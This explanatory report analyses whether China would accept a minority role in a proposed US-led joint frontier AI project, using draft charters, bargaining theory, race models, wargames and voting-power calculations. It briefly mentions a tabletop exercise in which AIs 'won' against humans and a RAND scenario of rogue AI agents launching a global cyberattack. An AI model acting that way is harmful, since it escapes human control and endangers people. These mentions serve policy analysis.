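# Whether China Would Accept a Junior Role in a Joint Frontier AI Project

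## What a joint AI project is and what junior status in it would mean

A joint AI project is a single programme that several governments own and oversee. It develops frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time, and limits what its members may develop outside it. No such project exists, but researchers have drafted several. The more detailed drafts give the United States most of the votes or let it make the decisions alone, because it dominates the field and because the drafters doubt that Washington would sign anything that gave it less control. China is the obvious other party. The drafters generally presume that it trails the United States, so its role would be a junior one. Whether China would accept that role depends on what junior status involves and on what it could get by refusing.

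The case for pooling efforts rests on money and time. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, put the cost of the computing cluster for a frontier model in 2030 at hundreds of billions of dollars, more than almost any company can risk. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, gives more weight to time, arguing that a project far ahead of everyone else can slow down when it meets a safety problem, while a developer with rivals close behind cannot. The project would lose that ability if its members kept competing outside it. The limit on outside work is therefore central to the idea, and would probably be the largest sacrifice for a country with strong AI companies of its own.

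### A project, a treaty or a dialogue

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, describes a project to build AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. Under its draft treaty, a member may train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP only with the project's approval and under oversight to verify that the model is not gaining the ability to automate AI research. FLOP (floating-point operations) are single steps of arithmetic, and their total is the usual measure of the computation used to train a model. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by Belfield's figure, a fiftieth of that threshold.

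Much scientific cooperation involves no such limit. Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, sorted proposals for new AI bodies into seven models, one of which is joint research. The usual example is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, whose members share expensive machines and remain free to do physics elsewhere. Some AI proposals add an enforcement arm to stop anyone else from doing the work. The precedent for these is the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have given an international authority a monopoly over nuclear activities. China could join a body like CERN at little risk, but joining a monopoly would be riskier because a member that regretted it would have no programme of its own to go back to.

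Under a treaty that only limits AI, each country keeps control of its own laboratories and the countries build nothing together. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit new training above 10²⁴ FLOP, monitor training between 10²² and 10²⁴, and track the world's AI chips to check compliance. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* also involves no joint development. In that scenario, the two countries hold back superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. The Planned Obsolescence blog post *total research transparency would be nice* describes that plan, at its most basic, as "an arms control deal".

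Rank matters less in this kind of deal because the same cap can bind both sides. The trailing side may even gain. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a game-theoretic model of a pause between two AI powers, the follower can catch up with the leader if the pause comes late in the period of rapid progress. So if China signed a cap, that would be poor evidence that it would accept a minority vote in a laboratory run by another state.

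Some drafts combine a cap with a shared laboratory. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals from 2023 onwards and found several with a higher threshold above which only one international institution may develop AI. For the proposed Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, that threshold is 10²⁴ FLOP. GPT-4 was trained with twenty times that much compute, so a member of MAGIC would give up all its own frontier work and much of its work well behind the frontier. Drafts like this one propose joint projects, even when they are called treaties.

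A dialogue commits governments to very little beyond attending. The United States and China set one up in September 2026. Both governments' statements, printed in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), provide for an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents. The White House calls it a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese text calls it an "AI Dialogue". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that both leaders had agreed on "Super Intelligence".

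### Votes, access and control

Junior status means having fewer votes, less access or less control over staff and hardware than the leading member. Access and control may matter more than votes to a state that does not trust the leader, though discussion tends to focus on votes, which are easy to count.

The drafts give junior members anything from a formal minority share of the votes to no vote. Belfield considered consensus, one vote per state, and the weighted voting used by the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Each carries a risk of gridlock or of the United States being outvoted, so he thought it more likely that the United States would decide and would notify or consult the others, who could object or leave. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) would give other countries more say on a small number of decisions, but the United States would still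 "call the shots day to day".

Members could also have different levels of access. At the lowest level, a member sends requests to the model and receives answers through an API, while the model stays on the project's computers. At the highest, it receives the weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. In a dispute, the project can cut off an API at once, but a state with a copy of the weights can go on running them. Belfield allows for either arrangement, with monitoring to stop licensed holders from copying the weights. He compares this to the F-35 fighter programme, which has three tiers of partner according to money contributed, technology transferred and place in the queue. Brundage adds intermediate options, such as remote use of a weaker version, or a weaker model inside a secure data centre abroad.

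Control concerns the site, the hardware and the people in charge. Belfield would put the clusters on American soil and have the American national security community run their physical, cyber and personnel security. He notes that many US government facilities require staff to be citizens and to have no close family in adversary states. Few engineers from China could meet those requirements. If the project adopted similar rules, China might have a vote and API access but nobody on site who could confirm what the machines were doing.

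Brundage argues for concentrating AI capabilities physically while distributing the power over them. This is attractive, but it works only as long as the host respects the shared decisions. Forethought worries that the host might not, and its "Intelsat for AGI" charter, named after the satellite consortium, shows how a state could be junior to the United States in votes but equal to it in the means of stopping a takeover. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other founding members would hold 15% between them. Yet the leaders of every founding member would have access to the data centres' kill switches, and each founding member would hold part of the encrypted weights.

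Forethought invites China to join only as a later member, not as a founding member. A founding member is a state that signs the project's first treaty and holds rights that later members lack. China would have neither the switches nor a piece of the weights.

### Four possible answers

A trailing state can join if it is invited. Under Forethought's draft, it pays into the project and stops its own frontier training unless the project approves it. It receives a share of the profits, some influence over decisions and the right to buy frontier chips.

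A country can also stay out of the project and obey its limits. Forethought describes such a country as "in good standing" and would give it restricted use of the models, trade in AI products, a fraction of the profits and a commitment that nobody will use the project's AI to violate its sovereignty. Only members would have the right to buy frontier chips. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues for treating outsiders well because the first AGI project might grow into something like a world government. That may be right, but better terms for obedient non-members also weaken the incentive to join, because a minority vote adds less to what a country would get by staying out.

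Or it can stay out and compete, training whatever it likes. The penalty in Forethought's scheme is exclusion from all AI-related trade.

China's remaining option is to found a rival project with other states, which Forethought calls an "Airbus for AGI". The idea was conceived with America's allies in mind. Belfield imagines them combining Dutch and East Asian chipmaking, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap Canadian, French and Scandinavian electricity, and even then he rates it "very much a second-best alternative". China could not count on most of those partners. It could offer other countries its open-source AI, and Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that Beijing was courting the rest of the world with it in the same weeks as it talked to Washington. But gaining friendly users for Chinese models would not bring a rival project the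 chips it needed.

A state's outside option is what it can expect if it stays out, and a rational government will compare any offer of membership with the best of the three ways of refusing. Belfield writes that an adversary that cannot win a race to a given level of AI can accept American dominance, reach an agreement, or threaten coercion, which might mean sanctions, espionage, cyberattacks, blockades or strikes. Threats complicate the comparison because a state can combine coercion with any form of refusal, and the prospect of it may improve the terms on offer. Belfield's list assumes that the adversary has lost the race, so a government that thinks it can still win has less reason to choose any of these options.

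The main argument for joining rests on the same premise. Forethought reasons that if the United States would otherwise build AGI alone, other countries would lose any say over it and most of the benefits, and at worst would face "total disempowerment". This argument is close to decisive for New Zealand. China already has a large AI programme, so the argument is only as strong for China as the belief that this programme will fall short.

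### Why the drafts treat China as the trailing state

The presumption is mostly about AI chips, the specialised processors that do the parallel arithmetic training requires. A frontier model needs thousands of them. Belfield points out that at many steps of the supply chain only one to three companies in the world can do the work, that most of these are in the United States or allied countries, and that American-led export controls restrict China's ability to buy the best chips or build its own. If more computing power keeps producing better models, as he assumes, it follows almost automatically that China will continue to lag.

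He acknowledges that his scenarios are much weaker if the assumption fails, for example because algorithms improve greatly. Developers can also gain abilities without owning the hardware that first produced them, by using open-weight models or distillation. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so a laboratory can start from a model that somebody else paid to train. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the same abilities.

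A shortage of chips therefore does not establish how far behind Chinese models are, which has to be measured. A government weighing a permanent minority share will consider where it expects to stand in five years as well as today's gap, and if it expects to catch up, it has good reason to wait. Belfield was also writing in September 2024, which is a long time ago in this field.

### The evidence and its common weakness

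Several kinds of evidence bear on whether China would accept a junior role. Bargaining theory and simulation games can show when a weaker party would sign, but only for aims that the modeller chose or a player acted out. Calculations from proposed charters are exact, but they cover only formal power. Measurements of China's lag in AI and of its chip production help show what it could achieve without joining. Historical cases involve real decisions by trailing states, including China, but about other technologies. Chinese speeches, expert writing and official conduct are the most direct evidence, although governments often take harder positions in public than in negotiations.

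All of these share the weakness that nobody has offered China a seat, vote share or guarantee that its officials could accept or turn down. The three Trump–Xi summits of 2026 did not come close to such an offer. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* described the discussion of AI and chips at the May meeting as surprisingly muted. The September meeting produced the dialogue and the incident channel. In November, just after Washington had tightened its limits on chip exports to China, the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The drafters have not pressed for an offer either. Forethought leaves China off its list of founders on the presumption that the United States would refuse, and Belfield dismisses a project between the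 two countries as "neither feasible nor desirable", largely for fear of espionage.

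## Bargaining models and simulation games: when a weaker state joins

Whether China would do better inside a joint project than outside it depends on what it thinks membership is worth, how likely the leader is to keep its promises, what it would lose by accepting a lower rank, and how good its alternatives are. Bargaining theory shows how these factors interact and why a deal that would benefit both sides may still fail, but it cannot supply values for the factors themselves.

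### The participation condition

Let *c* be the state's confidence that the leader will keep its promises, *G* the gain from membership if it does, and *L* the loss if it does not. Let *S* be the cost of accepting a lower status, which the state pays in both cases, and *O* the value of its outside option. The state should join if

*cG* − (1 − *c*)*L* − *S* > *O*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that membership is worth 20 to the weaker state if the leader keeps its promises and −40 if the leader breaks them. Lower status subtracts 3 either way, and staying out is worth 5. If the state is 80% confident that the leader will keep its promises, the expected gain is 16 and the expected loss is 8. Subtracting 3 for status leaves 5, the same as staying out. The state therefore needs about 80% confidence in the leader to join, which is a lot of trust to place in a rival.

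| Terms | Confidence needed |
|---|---|
| Original example | 80% |
| No status cost | 75% |
| Gain of 30 instead of 20 | 69% |
| Guarantees that cut the loss from 40 to 10 | 60% |
| Outside option of −10 instead of +5 | 55% |
| Loss of 10 and outside option of −10 | 10% |

Status makes little difference here only because the example assigns it a small value. If the loss of status were set at 15, joining would be only as good as staying out, even with complete confidence in the leader.

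The effect of a better offer depends on how much the weaker state already trusts the leader. A state with only 30% confidence and an outside option of −10 would join if guarantees cut its possible loss from 40 to 18. If the loss stayed at 40, the leader would have to raise the promised gain from 20 to 70 to get the same result. A distrustful state discounts benefits promised for later, so increasing them is an inefficient way to win it over.

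The leading state can also make refusal worse for the weaker one. Belfield treats access to advanced AI chips as a key incentive in every institution he proposes. Participants can buy the chips, and states that reject the rules cannot import them. But pressure may reduce trust. Suppose China has 70% confidence in Washington, and the United States lowers China's payoff for staying out from +5 to −10. China now needs only 55% confidence to join, so it should. But if the pressure lowers its confidence to 50%, it still stays out.

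The example also assumes that a state that stays out is safe from betrayal, which favours staying out. A leader that would break its word to a member might treat an outsider just as badly. If an outsider gets +5 from a trustworthy leader and −40 from an untrustworthy one, joining requires only 20% confidence, because the loss from a hostile leader is the same either way. Distrust of the United States is a good reason for China to refuse only if refusing would protect China, which depends on whether its own AI programme could keep it safe.

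### The commitment problem

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when a settlement would spare both sides the losses of war. He found two convincing answers. The first is that states have private information about their strength and reasons to misrepresent it. The second is a commitment problem, in which at least one state would have an incentive to break the agreement later and nobody could enforce it. A commitment problem can make a promise worthless even when both sides know each other's motives perfectly.

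Fearon's simplest case has a rising state and a declining one. The rising state wants to avoid war while it is still weak. It can concede everything currently at stake, but it cannot commit to keeping its demands modest once it is strong. If the declining state expects to lose enough power, no concession today makes up for what it will have to accept later, so it attacks. On his account, the declining state fears the peace terms a stronger rival will impose, and it need not fear an invasion.

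In a joint project on American soil, the United States would be the rising side and China the declining one. Before it joins, China has some ability to make trouble, and it has working laboratories, trained staff and its own computing clusters. It would have to give up much of its laboratories, staff and clusters to become a member. If the project then succeeded, the United States could reopen the terms on profits, model access or votes, and China would have less to bargain with than when it signed.

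Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, turned this reasoning into a general condition. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the total prize after subtracting what each side could secure by force. In his example of preventive war between patient states, if fighting destroys a fraction *d* of the prize, the declining state fights when its chance of winning is about to fall by more than *d*/(1 − *d*). If war would destroy 20% of the prize, the declining state therefore fights when it expects that chance to fall by more than 25 percentage points.

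A state that refuses a joint project usually goes on racing, which wastes less than a war. If the same formula applied and racing wasted only 5% of the prize, an expected fall of just over 5 points would be enough to prevent a deal. If a race had a 40% chance of destroying everything, the deal could survive a fall of up to 67 points. The comparison is loose, because war in Powell's model settles the dispute permanently and a race may not. Still, it suggests that Beijing's willingness to accept a loss of bargaining power would depend heavily on how likely it thinks a race is to end in catastrophe.

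Speed makes the problem worse because the parties can only adjust the terms between shifts in power. If power moves by a few points a year, the leader can compensate the junior member as power shifts. AI that automates AI research might produce the same total shift between two meetings of the project's council. The hope of future cooperation wouldn't restrain the leader much either. Fearon compares such cases to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Tit-for-tat fails here because it punishes a betrayal in the next round, and the victim may not survive until then.

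The thing under negotiation can itself be a source of power, as strategic territory is. Powell reports Fearon's finding that states can keep making concessions without fighting as long as each small concession shifts power only slightly. The risk of fighting arises when a concession causes a jump in power, such as giving up a mountain pass that gives whoever holds it a large military advantage. In Powell's version, the jump has to be fairly large, again at least *d*/(1 − *d*). This favours a gradual entry in which China winds down its training runs in steps and receives something it can keep at each one. It also means that a sudden gain in ability inside the project could cause the arrangement to collapse halfway through.

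Fearon argues that if a rising state can reliably transfer some of the sources of its new strength, it may have an incentive to do so, because the transfer removes the other side's reason to fight. Forethought's plan to divide the encrypted weights among founding members is a transfer of this kind, but China would not be a founder.

The danger of a refusal gives the leader a reason to look for such transfers. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and concludes that commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops it. If that is right, a breakdown would also harm the United States, and Washington would gain something from making a promise that China could believe.

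The leader has doubts too. NIPP (2026), a US think tank paper, argued that China gains from any rule that slows everyone else because it is behind, and that Communist Party members would make sure nobody in China obeyed the rule. This is a hostile opinion, but a US government that shared it would demand intrusive inspection before giving China anything of value. *Cooperating against Catastrophe (2026)*, a model of AI firms that agree to slow down together, gives a less partisan reason for worry. New abilities stay inside a firm for a time before rivals can see them, and the longer this lag, the larger the lead a cheating firm can build before anyone responds. In a joint project, the lag would worry China more than the United States, because the host would normally see new results first.

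### Waiting or settling early

Because membership would be hard to reverse, China should compare the offer with what it expects staying out to be worth over several years. In the worked example, if China expects to catch up, staying out is worth 12 instead of 5, and it needs 92% confidence to sign. If it expects to fall further behind, the value of staying out drops to −10, and it needs 55%. A lagging state that expects to lose ground therefore has a reason to settle early.

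The leader makes the opposite calculation. If both governments expect the gap to widen, China wants to sign now, but the United States may get better terms by waiting. If both expect it to narrow, the United States should make a generous offer now, and China should decline it. A deal is most likely when each side fears it will lose ground, or when both see the race itself as the main danger.

Optimism on both sides has the reverse effect. Fearon points out that before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, the two countries' estimates of their own chances of victory added up to more than 100 percent. Japan knew things about its army that Russia did not, but simply saying so would not have convinced the Russians, and explaining its war plan would have made the plan less likely to work. A Chinese government with an undisclosed advance in chipmaking would have the same difficulty, because proving that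 it deserved better terms might require revealing suppliers that the United States could then cut off.

Settling early also protects a declining state only if the terms last. The follower in *Agreements Have a Clock* can use a late pause to catch up because it keeps its own laboratories. A junior member of a joint project would not have that chance. If it joined because it expected to become weaker, it would be relying on the leader's restraint when it was least able to enforce it.

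### Voice, restraint and relative gains

Some theories of institutions are more hopeful. Grieco, writing about European monetary union in 1996, argued that weaker but still influential states will help to build common rules with a stronger partner if the rules give them an effective voice, meaning enough say to prevent or at least soften the partner's domination. On this view, China might prefer an America that has to argue its case in a council to one that acts alone. But for China's voice to be effective, its votes would have to change some decisions. Otherwise, its seat would provide only information and a place to complain, and a state as large as China can already complain elsewhere.

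In *After Victory* (2001), Ikenberry considered the same bargain from the leading state's side. He argued that such a state can gain by limiting its own power through institutions. It gives up some immediate gains, and in return weaker states accept an order that will outlast the peak of its power. The weaker states get some protection against domination and abandonment. According to Ikenberry, democracies find this easier because other governments can watch their decisions and try to influence them.

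Under his theory, Washington has reason to offer China more than it would have to on the strength of its superiority alone. The theory applies best to a leader that expects its advantage to fade and wants to preserve a favourable order. A government that expects AGI to make its lead permanent has less reason to seek the consent of others. An institution can make breaking a promise more damaging to the state that breaks it, but a state with a large enough AI advantage might be able to withstand almost any such damage.

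Even a deal that benefits China might benefit the United States more. Grieco argued in 1988 that states care about this gap as well as their own gains. He expressed a state's satisfaction as *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*), where *V* is its own payoff, *W* is its partner's, and *k* is its sensitivity to the gap. If a project gave China 20 and the United States 60, and *k* were one half, China would value the deal at zero.

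Staying out would also leave a gap between China and the United States. Suppose that without China the United States would still get 50 and China would get 5. With *k* at one half, refusal is worth −17.5 to China, much worse than zero. Concern about relative gains is a reason to refuse only when membership widens the gap by enough to outweigh what China gains for itself. Membership would do that if China could come close to the frontier alone, but it might not if China would otherwise fall further behind.

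Snidal replied to Grieco in 1991 that relative gains matter most when there are only two states and that their effect falls quickly as the number grows. When there are several, a state that refuses a deal to deny one rival an advantage loses ground to the others that accept. AI is close to the two-state case because two countries dominate the field, though a project that included Europe, Japan and India would be further from it. Powell, also in 1991, argued that states worry about a rival's larger gain when the rival could use it to attack them with acceptable losses. If that is right, concern about relative gains stems from the commitment problem, and protection against coercion should make China less concerned about who gets the larger share.

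In *Invest, Hold Up, or Accept?* (2016), Kastner, Pearson and Rector applied similar reasoning to China's record in multilateral bodies. They explained its behaviour by whether China or the established powers have better outside options, and whether those powers regard China's contribution as indispensable. When they need China and it can manage without an agreement, China has an incentive to hold up the arrangement and demand concessions. When they need China but it would suffer more than they would from a failure, it has reason to invest. When its contribution is not essential, China tends to accept what others have built and contribute little.

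A joint AI project could aim to be first without China's participation, but it could not stop dangerous development everywhere if a large Chinese programme remained outside the agreement. China would therefore have the most leverage over a project whose main aim is safety. The theory's mildest outcome, passive acceptance, fits this case poorly. Passive membership of many international bodies requires little of a country, but a member of this project would have to shut down part of an industry.

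### What AI race models imply for a laggard

The outside option is partly a race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a given level of capability and chooses how much performance to give up for safety. The team with the best remaining performance wins, and the less care it took, the more likely a disaster is. Enmity ranges from zero, where a team does not mind who wins, to one, where a rival's safe victory is as bad for it as a disaster. The paper reports that additional teams and greater enmity can both raise the danger, and that, surprisingly, better information about other teams raises it too.

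*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adapts the model to two states and adds luck, so the more capable state does not always win. Without luck, and with both capabilities known, its equations match the earlier model. In that case, the leader's safety level equals the gap in capability divided by enmity, capped at one. The laggard's safety level is that figure multiplied by one minus enmity, so the laggard always takes more risk than the leader.

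With enmity at 0.9 and a gap of 0.45, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, which means an even chance of disaster if it wins. The laggard chooses 0.05 and has an expected payoff of 0.05, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1. If the gap widens to 0.9, the leader chooses complete safety and the laggard's payoff rises to 0.1. So in this model, a state that is going to lose does better when it is far behind than when it is close, because the leader doesn't have to sacrifice safety to win.

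That helps the laggard little when enmity is high. If enmity were 0.3, the same distant laggard would get 0.7. The laggard gains far more from defeat becoming less harmful than from a change in its position. In these terms, a joint project would lower enmity if it gave China secure benefits and protection from coercion, but it would change very little if it gave China a seat and left it exposed.

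*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause (2021)*, which restates the original model for AI firms, adds a point about timing. Before the competitors learn their capabilities, each has an equal chance of winning. With two competitors, each one's expected payoff is the average level of safety multiplied by one minus half of enmity, so both would gain from an early agreement to treat the loser well. China and the United States already know something about their relative capabilities, so the leader knows that it would probably be the one making concessions to the loser.

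Emery-Xu and colleagues found that when luck matters, so that small advantages do not guarantee victory, both sides generally take fewer risks. The race is then safer if states know each other's capabilities than if they keep them secret, since states that discover a wide gap compete less. Openness is more dangerous than secrecy only when small leads are decisive, because states that find themselves close together then abandon safety to win. The researchers also found that races are more dangerous when the risk depends on the loser's conduct as well as the winner's. That gives a laggard some bargaining power, because if a careless Chinese programme could harm everyone, the United States has a reason to offer China something in return for restraint.

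Their capabilities are fixed, however, so the laggard cannot catch up by research or theft. A dynamic model by Stafford and others removes that limit. As Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise it, a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. None of these models lets the laggard join the leader, but they describe what might happen if it refused. Their main lesson is that a hostile laggard may prefer to race, despite the danger, rather than let the leader win safely.

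There is weak experimental evidence that people behave this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately but increased a player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each extra round had a 20% chance of being the last.

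The experimenters had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful and that personal attitudes to risk would matter. The data supported neither prediction. In a later, exploratory analysis of 338 participants, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and those who were behind chose it more often than those who were ahead. The effect of position was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The risk fell on the individual player rather than on both, and players could not leave the race or merge with the other side. The result makes it plausible that a trailing government would gamble, but the experiment did not test whether it would accept a fair offer.

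### Role-play exercises

In role-play, players can propose a treaty or a joint laboratory at any time, which is the one move the race models leave out. The longest-running example is Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise in which participants play governments, including those of the United States and China, and AI companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Its facilitators report that across 43 games over four years, international agreements emerged repeatedly, as did doubts about whether they would hold. Good outcomes almost always required coordination between players who had strong incentives to compete.

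The facilitators described patterns they remembered across games rather than counting how often the China team accepted fewer votes, so their account gives no acceptance rate or standard set of terms. In the games, players who started as rivals often sought an agreement once the dangers became vivid, then found it hard to make the agreement robust. This fits the commitment problem well, though players who have read about AI safety may also arrive expecting cooperation to be the right answer.

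The result can depend heavily on which government the organisers make cautious. In one session of a tabletop exercise on AI futures, a competent US government that took the danger seriously led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In another, the organisers gave that role to China, which regarded both extinction and American dominance of AI as unacceptable. The other players behaved as they expected the real actors to behave, and the AIs won easily. One session of each proves little, but the contrast illustrates how China may want an agreement and still lack the leverage to get one on terms it can accept.

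Other exercises leave out China's decision. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants play senior American officials who must recommend a response to a crisis, and no player can accept or refuse an offer on China's behalf. RAND ran a scenario about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents four times, and participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI itself. This is useful evidence about how the leader might behave. A junior member would want to know whether an unexplained accident could lead Washington to treat it as an enemy, and in these games that depended on a judgment the officials had to make quickly.

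When someone plays China in a simulation, they bring their own theory of what Beijing wants. George Mason University's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) notes that human role-play of adversaries depends on which analysts are available and on their biases. An analyst who thinks the Communist Party cares mainly about survival may accept a minority vote in return for security guarantees. One who thinks it cares mainly about national rank may refuse the same offer. The game then reproduces the disagreement between analysts. Running it many times with similar players would make the result look more certain without making it more accurate.

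The university's own exercise, a wargame about NATO in the Arctic, tested whether an AI system could play the adversary. An AI player could make it easy to run the same negotiation hundreds of times with different vote shares and penalties. The bias would remain, because a language model learns about Beijing largely from published writing, which contains many guesses about its private calculations and very few records of them. Former Chinese officials would be better players, particularly if the organisers gave them a written charter and changed one term at a time, but they would still risk nothing by accepting the terms.

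## How much power a minority vote gives: the arithmetic of proposed charters

Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" charter has the most detailed voting rules of any draft, so it is the best one for working out how much power a minority vote would give China. If China bought every share on offer, it would hold 23% of the votes but have no power over ordinary decisions. Under the stricter version of the rules, it would also have no power over major decisions as long as America's allies voted together.

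### The voting rules of "Intelsat for AGI"

The philosopher William MacAskill wrote the charter, which Forethought published in January 2026. Votes follow equity, so the United States has 52% of them and the eight other founding members (the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) have 15% between them. Countries in good standing share 10%, half of it divided equally and half by population. Non-founding members can buy the remaining 23% in stages. China, the EU, Taiwan (as "Chinese Taipei") and companies worth more than $1 trillion could all buy some of this, though companies get no votes.

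Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue, so a full 23% share would cost $230 billion.

Ordinary decisions need a simple majority of the votes, and major ones need two thirds. Major decisions include which company builds the AI, what constraints to put on its values, when to deploy a model or release its weights, which countries are in good standing, how to enforce the rules, and whether to amend the treaty. Forethought's summary of the charter also requires two thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, to agree to major decisions. The draft treaty text leaves out this requirement, which may be an oversight but makes a large difference to China.

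### How to measure voting power

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence. *De Facto Control* (2017), a paper on company law, gives the example of three shareholders with 50%, 49% and 1% of the votes. If a decision needs 51%, the largest shareholder can pass it with either of the others, so the holder of 49% has no more power than the holder of 1%. If the threshold rises to 67%, the two large shareholders need each other, so they have equal power and the small one has none.

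The Banzhaf index puts numbers on this. It starts from a list of every coalition that has enough votes to win. A member is critical to a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without it. The index is the number of times a member is critical, divided by the total for all members:

*β*ᵢ = *η*ᵢ / (*η*₁ + *η*₂ + … + *η*ₙ)

Here *η*ᵢ is the number of winning coalitions to which member *i* is critical. With the 51% threshold, three coalitions win: the largest shareholder with either of the others, and all three together. The largest shareholder is critical to all three coalitions and each of the others to one, so their indices are 60%, 20% and 20%.

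Game theorists call a member a dummy if its vote can never change the result. Petróczy (2025), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, gives the best-known case, Luxembourg in the Council of what is now the EU from 1958 to 1972. A decision needed 12 votes, and Luxembourg had one. The other members had two or four each, so the votes they cast together always came to an even number and could never total 11, the only total at which Luxembourg's vote would have mattered.

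*Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series* (2025) explains that the index assumes every coalition is equally likely. This is a serious weakness. It treats Japan as equally likely to side with China against the United States or with the United States against China, so the index probably overstates China's power. A score of zero does not depend on this assumption, because a dummy cannot change the result whichever coalition forms. The Shapley–Shubik index instead assumes that every order in which members might join a coalition is equally likely, and *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014) notes that it also gives a dummy zero.

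### China's power with 23% of the votes

For a first calculation, suppose China holds the whole 23%, all the equity carries votes, the other founders vote as one bloc, and the countries in good standing vote as another.

| Rule | United States | Other founders | Countries in good standing | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decisions: simple majority | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Major decisions: two thirds of votes | 60% | 20% | 0% | 20% |
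| Major decisions: two thirds of votes and of founders | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

The United States has 52% of the vote, so it decides ordinary matters alone. China, with 23%, has no more influence over these decisions than New Zealand, which has a fraction of 15%, because neither can change the result.

If major decisions need only two thirds of the votes, as in the treaty text, the United States needs a partner. It can reach 67% with its allies or 75% with China, so China and the allied bloc have equal power. This gives China something to bargain with, since Washington might make concessions to Beijing to override the Europeans. But China has no protection when the United States and its allies agree, which is probably when it would need protection most.

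The founders' test takes even that away, because the United States now has to win over its allies whatever China does. Once it has them, it already has 67% of the votes, so China's votes can't change the outcome.

China could not block a major decision even by voting with every other non-founder, because together they hold 33% of the vote and blocking a two-thirds decision takes more than 33⅓%. Amendments are major decisions, so the founders, if united, could rewrite the treaty, including the parts that protect China, without any outside votes. This is a simple case of the commitment problem. The charter is also interim, to be replaced within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. China might hope for a larger share in the final version, but it would be negotiating for it after the project had succeeded.

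### What changes if the founders disagree

One dissenting ally can deprive the founders of their two-thirds majority. If the eight allies split their 15% equally, each has 1.875%. If one of them votes no, the remaining founders have 65.1%, less than two thirds, and need votes from outside the group.

How much this helps China depends on the 10% set aside for countries in good standing. The charter makes votes proportional to equity, which suggests that this 10% counts. But many of its holders would not be members, and only countries with more than 1% of the investment sit on the board. The charter leaves unclear whether these holders vote and, if they do not, whether their shares still count towards the total. The next table keeps the founders' test but assumes that each ally votes independently.

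| Treatment of the 10% | United States | Each of the eight allies | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its holders vote as a bloc | 21% | 8% | 7% |
| It has no votes and drops out of the total | 25% | 9% | 0% |
| Nobody casts it, but it stays in the total | 20% | 8% | 19% |

If the holders vote as a bloc, the founders can seek their votes instead of China's. China then has slightly less power than each ally, despite having twelve times as many votes.

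If the 10% drops out, the two-thirds threshold falls to 60 of the remaining 90 points. The founders' test already requires at least five allies, and the United States and any five allies have 61.4 points. China is therefore a dummy again, meaning its vote can't change the outcome, even when the founders disagree.

In the last case, the unused votes work like votes against. Any decision then needs China's support unless the nine founders are unanimous, so China has almost as much power as the United States. This drafting choice, which Chinese negotiators would certainly notice even if few others did, can therefore move China's power from zero to nearly a fifth.

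Equity owned by companies raises the same problem. If companies cannot vote and their shares are left out of the voting total, every share they buy raises the American percentage of the vote. The United States reaches two thirds when the voting total falls to 78 points. If the 10% for countries in good standing is also left out, that happens once companies buy 12 of the 23 points on sale. The founders' test would then be the only limit on the United States.

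China would probably receive some of the 10% itself, but its population would entitle it to about 0.9 of a percentage point, which is too little to change any of these results.

### What would give China a veto

Suppose a member with a share *s* of the votes opposes a decision that needs a share *q*. The most that everyone else can gather is 1 − *s*. The decision fails if that is less than *q*, so the member can block it alone when

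*s* > 1 − *q*

At a two-thirds threshold, China would need more than a third of the votes to block a decision. If the United States kept its 52%, that would leave less than 15% for the rest of the world. With 23%, China would have a veto only if the threshold were above 77%. With a more realistic 15%, it would need a threshold above 85%.

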